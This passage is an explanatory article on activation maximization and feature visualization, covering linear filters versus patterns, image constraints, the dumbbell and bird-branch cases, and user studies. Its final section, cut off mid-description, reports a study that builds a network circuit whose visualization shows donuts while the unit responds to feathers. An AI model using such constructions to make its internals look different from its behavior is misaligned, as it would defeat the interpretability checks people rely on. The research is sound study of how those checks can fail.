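# What the maximizing input of a learned representation reveals about what it encodes

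## Maximizing inputs, typical inputs and a linear example

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between those units. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training. One old method is to look for the input that activates the unit most strongly.

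The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that a bar of light at certain positions and orientations made the cell fire strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the modern methods, opens with that experiment. In an artificial network every connection can be inspected, so an experimenter can use calculus to find which small change to the input would raise the response. A computer can then build an input that produces a strong response from scratch, so the experimenter doesn't have to wait to come across one.

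Searching for the input that maximizes a unit's activation often produces one that looks nothing like the inputs that ordinarily activate it. This strange input may show what the unit has learned, or only how it responds to inputs far from any that occur in nature. Which is true depends partly on what "learned" means. An example with two numbers as input illustrates the ambiguity.

### The search for a maximum

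A representation is any quantity that a model has learned to compute from an input. It can be the activation of a single unit, which is the number the unit outputs, or a weighted sum of many units' activations, which corresponds to a direction in activation space. It can also be the score that an image classifier assigns to a category such as "bell pepper", or the score that a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, assigns to an answer. Each of these gives one number a(x) for every input x, so we can ask which x makes that number highest.

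A search for a class's maximizing input can maximize either the class's raw score or its probability. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A search on the probability can therefore succeed by lowering the scores of rival classes as well as by raising the score of its own class. A search on the raw score does nothing to keep the rival scores low. For example, Nguyen and colleagues write that an image that maximizes the raw score for the hartebeest, an African antelope, is likely to excite the impala unit as well, because the two animals look alike.

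Just as much depends on the search space, the set of inputs that the search may return. It might contain every possible grid of pixels, every string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or only fluent text. The maximizing input is the member of the search space S on which the representation takes its highest value:

x* = argmax a(x), over all x in S.

For a deep network, nobody can check every input in S, so in practice "maximizing input" refers to the best input a search has found.

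For images, the usual search method is gradient ascent, which Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced for this purpose under the name "activation maximization". It works as follows.

1. Start from an image of random pixels, x₀, and leave the network's connection strengths frozen.
2. Run the network on the image and read off a(x).
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast a(x) would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The same routine that computes gradients for training does the work here.
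4. Move every pixel a small step in proportion to its gradient: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε·∂a/∂xₜ, where ε is the step size.
5. Repeat until the activation passes a chosen threshold or a set number of steps has gone by.

The procedure climbs from its starting point, so it can end on a local peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. When it searches all pixel grids without restriction, it often produces high-frequency noise that people cannot recognize but the network classifies as, say, a bell pepper. Miao and Matveev (2025) describe the same problem in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, where the results differ from real images in their extreme pixel values and regular fine patterns. Most researchers therefore add a natural-input constraint, a penalty, generator or sampling rule that keeps the search close to naturally occurring inputs.

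### Three inputs and two senses of "encodes"

The phrase "the input that activates this unit" can pick out any of three things.

A typical activating input comes from the natural distribution and activates the representation clearly but not extremely. For example, ordinary photographs on which a unit is moderately active are typical activating inputs.

The strongest natural example is the input in a dataset on which the representation is highest. It is a real input but an extreme one, and it depends on the dataset. Researchers commonly inspect the nine strongest images for a unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these nine may show only one of several kinds of image to which the unit responds. They also note that it is unclear which part of a real image matters. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the cause may be the bird or the branch. Even a large dataset may lack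 the most informative images.

The maximizing input need not be natural at all. It answers to the search space and to nothing else.

The confusion of inputs rests on a second confusion, about what it means to say that a unit "encodes" something. The claim can be about natural inputs, meaning what is probably in front of the camera when the unit is active. This depends on both the model and the world, so it can change if the world changes while the model stays the same. The claim can also be about the function of the input that the unit computes, which depends only on the model and determines how the unit's output would change if the input were altered. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, similarly distinguish the signal a network detects from the function it uses to extract that signal.

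The distinction matters in practice in brain research, where it received its clearest mathematical treatment. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) contrast two users of brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (printed in *NeuroImage*, February 2014). A surgeon deciding where to cut must know where in the recordings a mental function shows up, while the builder of an interface for paralyzed patients only needs a formula that extracts the patient's mental state accurately. A surgeon who looked for large weights in the builder's formula could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

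### The linear example

The smallest case in Haufe and colleagues has two measurement channels. Channel one picks up a signal of interest s together with a strong disturbance n, for instance the heartbeat. Channel two picks up the disturbance alone:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

They leave the sizes open. Let s and n be independent Gaussian quantities with mean zero, and let s have standard deviation 1 and n standard deviation 3. Channel one is then a poor guide to the signal, with a correlation of only 0.32. Subtracting channel two removes the disturbance altogether, so the readout with weights w = (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly:

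w·x = x₁ − x₂ = s.

A training procedure that rewards accuracy will arrive at this readout, since nothing can do better.

The readout has no maximizing input over all pairs of numbers, because it grows without limit. For example, (10, −10) gives 20 and (100, −100) gives 200. The search needs a bound, and the natural choice is to fix the length of the input, √(x₁² + x₂²), at some value r. The maximizing input is then (r/√2, −r/√2), which points along (1, −1). Gradient ascent moves in the same direction, because the gradient of a linear readout is w at every point. From the ordinary input (4, 3), whose readout is 1, steps of size 0.5 lead to (4.5, 2.5), then (5, 2), and after ten steps to (9, −2), whose readout is 11. The steps first remove the positive disturbance in channel two and then make that channel negative.

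By contrast, the natural inputs with a readout of t all have s = t, while n can be anything, so they have the form (t + n, n). Since n averages zero for every t, their average is (t, 0). The second channel is absent from this average, which is consistent with x₂ being statistically independent of the signal, so that a high readout gives no information about x₂.

In a dataset of a million natural inputs, the largest s is about 4.9, so the strongest natural example is about (4.9 + n, n), where n is whatever disturbance that input happened to have. It might be (6.9, 2) or (1.9, −3). Someone studying only this input could easily read meaning into its second number, much as with the bird and the branch. Averaging the top nine inputs reduces the disturbance to a third of its typical size.

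| Input | Value | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Average natural input with readout 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Strongest of a million natural inputs | (4.9 + n, n) | about 4.9 |
| Maximizing input at the usual length of natural inputs, 4.36 | (3.08, −3.08) | 6.16 |

A readout of 6.16 occurs on roughly one natural input in three billion. But the direction (1, −1) is not in itself unusual, since the short input (0.5, −0.5) is ordinary, with s = 1 and n = −0.5. Natural inputs with a high readout do not, on average, have a negative second number, so the maximizing input can mislead anyone who takes it as typical of them, even if it does not look strange.

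However, (1, −1) describes the function exactly, while the typical input is misleading. Raising x₂ by one unit while holding x₁ fixed lowers the readout by one, but someone who saw only (t, 0) would conclude that channel two plays no part. A detector built from the typical input alone would read channel one and ignore channel two, which gives the poor correlation of 0.32.

Kindermans and colleagues, who carry the same toy example over to neural networks, observe that the direction of the maximizing input depends mostly on the disturbance. Suppose that channel two picked up the disturbance at half strength, x₂ = n/2. The perfect readout would become (1, −2), and the maximizing input would change direction with it. The average natural input at readout t would stay at (t, 0), because the signal has not changed.

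### The general formulas

Both answers extend to any linear readout w·x, however many components x has. The readout cannot exceed the length of w times the length of x, and it reaches that bound only when x points in the same direction as w. So among inputs of a fixed length, the maximizing input is proportional to w.

For the typical activating input one needs the covariance matrix C of the natural inputs, a table with the variance of each component on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the average input at readout t is

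E[x | w·x = t] = t·Cw / (wᵀCw).

The numerator comes from the covariance between the input and the readout, which is Cw, and the denominator is the variance of the readout, wᵀCw. In the example, C has the rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), so Cw = (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0) and wᵀCw = 1, which gives (t, 0) again. Haufe and colleagues prove a more general theorem, for several readouts at once and without the Gaussian assumption. They call w the extraction filter and Cw, up to scale, the activation pattern.

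Filter and pattern point the same way only when Cw is a multiple of w, which means that w is an eigenvector of C. Haufe and colleagues state the condition as uncorrelated channels. But uncorrelated channels are enough for every readout only if they also have equal variances, and a particular w can be an eigenvector even when the channels are correlated. Haufe and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds, because real recordings hardly ever meet either condition.

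Even when w is close to an eigenvector of C, Cw can point in a very different direction from w. In the example, w is within two degrees of an eigenvector, yet Cw points 45 degrees away from w. Natural inputs vary 38 times as much along their main axis, roughly the diagonal on which both channels rise and fall together, as they do across it. The readout has only a small component along the main axis, but multiplying by C makes that component about as large as the component across it. This effect is not specific to the chosen numbers, because a good readout suppresses disturbances by being nearly orthogonal to them, and C magnifies its small remaining component along a disturbance more when the disturbance is stronger.

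The largest weight can even fall on a channel that carries no information about the class on its own. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes of recording have different averages on channel one but the same average on channel two. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It separates the classes better than channel one alone (a correlation with the class label of 0.92 against 0.83), because channel two helps cancel noise that the two channels share. The pattern computed from these weights is proportional to (1, 0).

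### What a natural-input constraint does

Suppose that the search now pays a price for unlikely inputs. For Gaussian data the logarithm of the probability density is, up to a constant, −½xᵀC⁻¹x, so a natural price to charge is a multiple of that quantity. The search then maximizes

w·x − (k/2)·xᵀC⁻¹x,

where k sets how heavily unlikeliness counts. At the maximum the gradient w − kC⁻¹x is zero, and solving for x gives

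x = Cw/k.

This is the direction of the typical activating input. In the example, the penalty is (k/2)(s² + n²/9). The readout depends only on s, so a nonzero disturbance n would increase the penalty without increasing the readout. The search therefore sets n to zero and returns (1/k, 0). With the natural-input constraint, the maximizing input resembles the inputs that ordinarily activate the readout, but it no longer shows that channel two enters the computation.

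The trick works only if the constraint contains the right statistics. A common and simple choice for images shrinks every pixel a little towards the average at each step. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a Gaussian assumption about images, but it treats all pixels as independent and equally variable. Under that assumption, the formula gives w/k, which is the unconstrained direction again, only shorter. A constraint with slightly wrong statistics gives a mixture. If the constraint used a covariance of 8 between the two channels when the true value is 9, the search would return a multiple of (2, −1), which again contains part of the disturbance. A strong constraint also carries the opposite risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful image prior can make it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the network or from the prior. The formula explains this, since the result is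 always a product of the two.

### Filters and patterns in trained networks

How much w and Cw differ in practice has to be measured. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known signal pattern. The weights of three trained classifiers correlated with that pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the type and strength of regularization. The patterns computed from those same weights correlated with it at 0.96 or better, so the weights' low correlations don't mean the classifiers were bad.

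Kindermans and colleagues examined VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the units below it, and they measured how much of the information about the unit's output lies in the direction of its weights. The weights captured some of it in the first layer but did little better than random directions in the higher layers, while directions estimated from the data did far better throughout. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) planted known features in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared classifier weights with patterns as ways of locating the feature inside a network. Classifier weights were better at separating images with the feature from images without it, but patterns lay closer to the feature's true direction at every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and on all three datasets with planted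 or synthetic features. The comparison may favor patterns slightly, because the true direction was itself measured as a shift in activations between matched images, but the gap fits the theory.

Language models show the same split. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two models to detect whether a state held what the model needed to answer correctly. To push a model towards the right answer, they used directions built from the average states of the two classes, separately for each question and using the known answers, rather than the classifiers' weights. Citing Haufe and colleagues, they explain that such weights also cancel noise and generally do not point along the difference between the classes, and they report that this holds for their own classifiers.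 Turning a single internal state to a direction built from the averages raised mean accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent in one model and from 52 to 86 percent in the other.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous family of directions running from a noise-cancelling filter to the difference of class averages. They used each direction both to detect a concept in a model's internal state and to push the model towards that concept. For a fair comparison, they held the side effect of pushing constant, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for pushing was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detecting was. This loosely resembles the constrained search,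 since limiting the damage to ordinary text also moves the best push away from the filter. For sentiment, a direction in between sometimes pushed harder than the difference of averages, but that advantage shrank or vanished with other texts.

All these measurements concern linear readouts, taken one layer at a time. A linear readout has a convenient property, which is that its maximizing input gives the whole function away. Whoever knows w, and knows that the readout is linear, can compute the response to any natural input, and with C can say which inputs typically produce a high one. A deep network offers no such guarantee, because it may compute one thing on ordinary inputs and another far away from them. Suppose that a model computes

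x₁ − x₂ + 10·max(0, −x₂ − 20).

The last term is zero unless x₂ falls below −20, which happens on fewer than one natural input in ten billion. On any realistic dataset the model still recovers s, and its strongest natural examples look the same as before. But a search over inputs of length 100 now ends near (9, −100), a point determined mostly by the extra term. The penalty on unlikely inputs prevents this only if it is strong enough. With k = 1 the best point is (−89, −90), where the disturbance is thirty standard deviations from its mean. The search returns to (1/k, 0) only when k exceeds 2.25.

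A maximizing input is faithful if it lets us correctly predict how the representation responds to natural inputs. For a linear readout, we can use algebra to work out what else we need to know to make those predictions. For image classifiers, language models and reward models, we can find out only by experiment when a maximizing input is faithful.

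## Feature visualization: images made to excite one unit

Feature visualization means building an image that strongly excites a chosen unit and treating it as a picture of what the unit detects. It uses the gradient ascent described above. Researchers have mostly worked on finding constraints that make the images recognizable without determining too much of what they show.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

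A unit in the first layer of a network responds to a weighted sum of the pixels, so its maximizing image is a picture of its weights. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted comparable pictures for units in the second and third layers. They used gradient ascent to change an image so that it excited a unit more, and after each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They had trained their networks on small images of handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs.

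Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. One of their two networks could also generate images, so they could compare the maximizing image with typical images for which the unit was on. The generated images looked like training examples, while the maximizing images looked more like parts of images. They suggested that the maximizing images may describe the unit more accurately, because many other units also shape a generated image. This contrast is much like the one between filter and pattern.

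Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labeled collection. They looked for an image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the raw score of the class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting images were understandable, though several aspects of a class appeared together in one picture. The penalty is the simple pixel-by-pixel one discussed earlier, which does nothing to make neighboring pixels agree.

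Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* that turning noise into a "banana" worked poorly until they required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They also started from existing pictures and amplified whatever a chosen layer responded to, so a cloud that looked slightly like a bird turned into a detailed bird.

Two years later, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined several constraints into a method that many later papers build on. One round goes as follows.

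1. Pad the current image by 16 pixels and shift it by a random amount of up to 16 pixels.
2. Rescale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
3. Run the network on this altered copy and read off the activation, either of one unit or of a whole channel, which is the same unit repeated at every position in the image.
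4. Compute the gradient and carry it back through the alterations to the numbers that describe the image. These are the strengths of waves of different frequencies, not pixel values.
5. Change those numbers by a small step that raises the activation.

They ran 2,560 rounds for each image.

### Why an unconstrained search returns noise

Without the random alterations and the frequency description, the same loop fills the image with fine-grained patterns. Olah and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why, but they trace part of the problem to the way networks shrink images from layer to layer, which creates patterns in the gradient that gradient ascent then copies into the image. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels between them fall under only one. A pixel's gradient adds up the contributions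 from all the positions that cover it, so in two dimensions some pixels receive four contributions, some two and some one, in a checkerboard arrangement. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest number in each small block, sends the gradient to one position in the block and none to the others.

If that is right, units close to the input should give cleaner pictures, because their gradients cross fewer such layers. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found this in an image generator, where a bare version of the search produced clear geometric and colored patterns for early layers. But uneven overlap can't be the only cause of the excess fine detail. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into separate square patches, so it has no overlapping filters of this kind. Yet Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper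 Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured far more fine detail in images optimized for a vision transformer than in photographs, even with the 2017 frequency description.

The training data is probably a second cause. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that natural images consist mostly of coarse structure, while the gradient often has large components in fine-grained directions. In terms of the linear example, natural inputs hardly vary along those directions, so a unit can have large weights there with almost no effect on its response to photographs, and training does little to remove them. A search over all pixel grids will still use them. The resulting noise is closely related to the fooling images that classifiers label with high confidence. However, Olah and colleagues found that a long enough search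 usually also brings up some of what the unit detects in real pictures.

### What each constraint does to the search

The most direct remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels. A common penalty, total variation, is the sum of the absolute differences. A row of eight pixels alternating between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, whereas a row with a single jump from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, so noise remains only if it raises the activation by a lot. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real fine detail, such as edges. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a penalty λR(x) amounts to assuming that images occur with probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Under total variation, uniform images are the most probable, so a result may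 be smooth only because of the penalty.

Optimizing in the frequency domain changes the search in a less obvious way. One can write any image as a sum of waves, from broad shadings to fine ripples. Olah and colleagues let the search adjust these waves, scaled so that each frequency carries equal energy, and they removed the correlations between colors as well. The peaks of the activation stay where they were, but the steepest way up changes. The linear example makes the change exact. Write the input as x = C^½z, where the components of z are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The gradient with respect to z is C^½w, and a step along it moves x by a multiple of

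C^½·C^½w = Cw.

Ascent in these coordinates therefore moves along (1, 0), the typical activating input, whereas ordinary ascent moves along (1, −1). For photographs, waves are roughly the right coordinates because the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them.

Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the new coordinates only speed up the ascent or also lead to different peaks. The result kept improving as they lengthened the run exponentially, which suggests that the ascent never reached a peak. Yet the new coordinates seemed to reduce noise even without any other constraint.

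Fel and colleagues turned the frequency description into a hard rule. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which fixes where its crests fall). Their method, MACO, holds every magnitude at its average over natural images and lets the search change only the phases, because people rely mainly on phase to recognize objects. They report that the 2017 method failed on modern architectures no matter how many random alterations they added, while MACO needed only random cropping and a little noise. Zhu and Cangelosi got better results with the older approach. Their images for a vision transformer's "ladybug" score show red and black spots, though in a diffuse arrangement. MACO's rule does little to determine an image's content. Random phases also satisfy it but give only a cloudy texture, so any recognizable object must come from the phases that the search selected.

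Randomly shifting and rotating the image during optimization changes the objective from the unit's activation on one image to its average activation over many slightly altered copies. A pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place loses its effect when the image moves by three pixels, while an eye or a wheel mostly keeps it. This constraint uses no information about what photographs look like.

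A generator network contains a lot of information about what photographs look like. In the version that the survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes, the generator has been trained to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into an image that resembles an ImageNet photograph. The search adjusts the list, using a gradient that passes back through the classifier and then the generator. Because pixels can no longer change independently of one another, the images have natural colors and coherent shapes. They also vary little and look much like the natural images that excite the unit most.

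This realism makes the image harder to interpret. If a generator has learned from photographs in which two things always occur together, it may draw both even when the unit responds to only one. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. The survey offers some evidence that a generator need not override the network. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped color channels, and the images they then made with a generator had the swapped colors. This result is reassuring about color but provides little evidence about whether a generator adds objects.

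Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale that runs from the free search to a search for the strongest natural examples. The free search avoids misleading correlations but has little connection to real use. The search for natural examples has the drawbacks already described.

### The arm and the missing bird

The best-known discovery made with this method came from a lightly constrained search. When Mordvintsev and colleagues made images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had failed to isolate the dumbbell, and suggested that it might never have been shown one without an arm holding it.

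Requiring neighboring pixels to be correlated can't produce an arm, so the arm must have come from the classifier. This is good evidence that arm-like shapes raise the dumbbell score, but weaker evidence about how the classifier handles real photographs, because the blog post reports no test on dumbbells lying on a floor and its explanation based on the training data was a guess.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes a case in which they tested what the synthetic images suggested. They used a generator to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still mentioned a bird in its caption. The synthetic images were faithful in the sense defined earlier, since they correctly predicted an error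 on an almost natural photograph. They were also informative despite the generator, which would, if anything, have favored showing a bird with the branch.

They had similar success with a network that recognizes activities in video. The clips they synthesized looked like unrelated frames from the same activity, such as a basketball game. This suggested that the network ignored frame order. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top labels stayed much the same.

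Real photographs can raise the same kind of suspicion. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) plotted one classifier's "Siberian husky" score over ImageNet photographs. Pictures of several dogs pulling a sled scored highest, and pictures with snowy backgrounds also scored high. They call the snow a potential spurious correlation. Huskies and snow tend to appear together, so a plot of scores can't settle whether snow raises the score by itself. Editing the snow out of a photograph could settle it, as erasing the bird did for the captioning network.

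### Units that respond to several kinds of image

A single maximizing image can also leave out some of what a unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied the class units of an ImageNet classifier, including the one for "grocery store". That unit has to respond to rows of produce, scenes with a cashier and storefronts seen from the parking lot, since photographs of the class include all of these. Starting the ascent from random noise does not determine which of them the image will show. Different regions can develop into different kinds of picture, and the result is a blend with inappropriate colors and mismatched parts.

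To fix this, they changed the starting point. They described each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class by its activations in a late layer of the network, arranged the photographs on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center and began the ascent from that blurry average. The "grocery store" unit now yielded separate images of produce, a cashier and a storefront. The "bell pepper" unit yielded a red pepper in one image and green ones in another, where earlier methods had mixed the two colors in a single image.

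The classifier's top labels for two of the grocery images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. This makes sense because many grocery photographs in the training data show rows of fruit. So an image can represent one facet of a unit well without being the unit's highest-scoring image or even belonging mainly to its class.

Given these results, the repeated arrival at one pattern from nine random starts in 2009 does not show that a unit responds to only one kind of image, at least in a large classifier, because there may be other peaks that random starts rarely reach. But the clustering can't tell us how many facets a unit has. It returns ten groups for any class, however uniform, and the averaged photographs already supply much of the layout and color.

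Olah and colleagues generated varied images without starting from photographs. They optimized several images at once and rewarded differences among them. One unit's ordinary maximizing image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. In the varied set, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they had fur texture in common. The dataset photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur. Rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details.

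For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. No single description fits all three, and Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that individual units may be the wrong things to visualize.

### Activation maximization in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work therefore targets the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. The search for a maximizing image has changed little. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to these features, with random alterations to the image and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighboring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make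 one image for all the units behind a classifier's decision, as a step towards explaining the decision in words.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. They compared raw units with sparse-autoencoder features in one layer. In both cases, searches that started from random noise produced only noise, so they started instead from images the model generated with the chosen unit or feature artificially strengthened. One raw unit reached an activation of 14.3, compared with an ordinary range of 3 to 5, and its images mixed fur with animal parts.

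The most interesting of the autoencoder features produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it had no object or texture in common, but the synthetic images helped Szokalski and Modrzejewski notice that the dataset images shared a diagonal composition. The maximizing image reached an activation of 10.6, far above the maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use, yet it still seems to have pointed to the right property. The strokes probably did not come from the starting images, which had no consistent diagonal. But the researchers chose their settings by eye, and their trial runs produced diagonal strokes for at least one other feature. Measuring the feature on new pictures with and without a diagonal would settle whether it responds to diagonal composition.

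Instead of maximizing a unit's activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as those for a set of real reference images. This discourages the repeated eyes or petals that older methods produce on modern networks, because a real photograph rarely contains so many. Participants in the paper's user study found the results easier to understand. However, the output is closer to a typical activating input than to a maximizing one. If the reference photographs of dumbbells all contained arms, plain matching would reproduce the arms whether or not the classifier used them. For units inside the network, *VITAL* addresses this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the picture also depends on that estimate.

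Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a distribution of images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to natural images as measured by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·a(x)),

where p is the distribution of natural images and β grows with the required activation. Each natural image stays in the distribution but gains weight according to how strongly it activates the feature.

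In the linear example, q is a Gaussian with mean βCw = (β, 0), which is the point the penalized search returned, with β = 1/k. Samples from q have the form (s + n, n), where s is scattered around β and the disturbance n varies as much as before, but the penalized search always returns the point where n is zero. As the number of dimensions grows, typical samples lie farther from the most probable point. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If these were independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image would be all zeros, but almost every sample would have a length close to 388. So even a search with a perfect model of natural images can return an image unlike any natural image.

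Zhou and colleagues sample from q by adding the gradient of the activation to each step of a diffusion model, the same type of image generator as Stable Diffusion. They compared the results with MACO's on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, at similar levels of activation. Four people and two AI models, without knowing which method was used, rated how clearly each set of four images shared a theme on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image model may hide unnatural patterns that a feature responds to.

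*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tested maximizing images on human brains. It used a model that predicts activity in the human visual system from the activations of an image network, and optimized images to maximize the predicted response of chosen brain regions. Brain scans showed that the images reliably activated those regions, which images that merely exploited quirks of the network would not have done. For a unit inside a network, the corresponding test is whether someone who has seen its maximizing image can predict its response to a new photograph. Ratings of the image's clarity do not measure this.

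## Tests of whether feature visualizations explain a unit's behavior

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues help people predict which of two new photographs will excite a unit more. They took channels from many layers of Inception-V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained to classify ImageNet images, which Olah and colleagues had also studied. In each trial of the main experiment, a participant saw nine reference images that excited a channel as strongly as possible and nine that excited it as little as possible. The references were either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose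 the one they thought excited the channel more.

The ten participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic images as references and in 92 percent with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected by chance. If participants always either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64 percent of trials with synthetic images and in 84 percent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

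In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72 percent of the time with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. People who had worked with image networks did no better than laypeople, so inexperience doesn't explain the gap. Showing only one strongly exciting image lowered accuracy to about 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. Participants did slightly better on channels hand-picked for their easily readable visualizations than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

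The photographs had an advantage because they came from the same extreme end of the same dataset as the right answer. A participant could match dogs with dogs without knowing whether the ears or the fur excited the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That supports the test as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that participants learned what causes the activation. The test was also easy by design, and Borowski and colleagues caution that synthetic images may help less when the two photographs participants choose between are less extreme.

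### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimization separates the features that cause an activation from those that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using a task in which overall resemblance is little help. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of the picture. They placed the square where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. If dog ears drive the channel, for example, the right answer is the copy with the ears in view.

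Fifty online participants saw synthetic references. Four other groups of fifty each saw one alternative: photographs, a mixture of synthetic references and photographs, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, or no references at all.

| References | Which photograph excites the channel more (Borowski and colleagues) | Which covered copy excites it more (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
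|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Participants also scored 66 to 67 percent with the mixed and blurred references. Simple rules that use no references come close. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63 percent, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

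Synthetic images should have given the highest accuracy here if they isolate causes, but they did not. Photographs no longer had an advantage either, which suggests that part of their earlier advantage came from resemblance. The task itself probably also lowered scores. A square of fixed size may cover only some of what drives the channel, and accuracy tended to rise when the two squares differed more in their effect. Accuracy varied more between channels than between kinds of reference. Participants did well on a channel that seems to respond to yellow and black, but on most channels they scored at chance or just above it.

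### A circuit that changes the visualization but not the behavior

People may predict a unit's behavior poorly because they misread the images or because the images are misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that the images can be misleading by building networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs.

They started with two units in the last layer of Inception-V1, a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They wanted a new unit A that responds to photographs as F does but has the visualization of D. To get it, they trained a small detector E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a visualization run, from the first noise to the finished picture. Three more units complete the circuit:

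B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C

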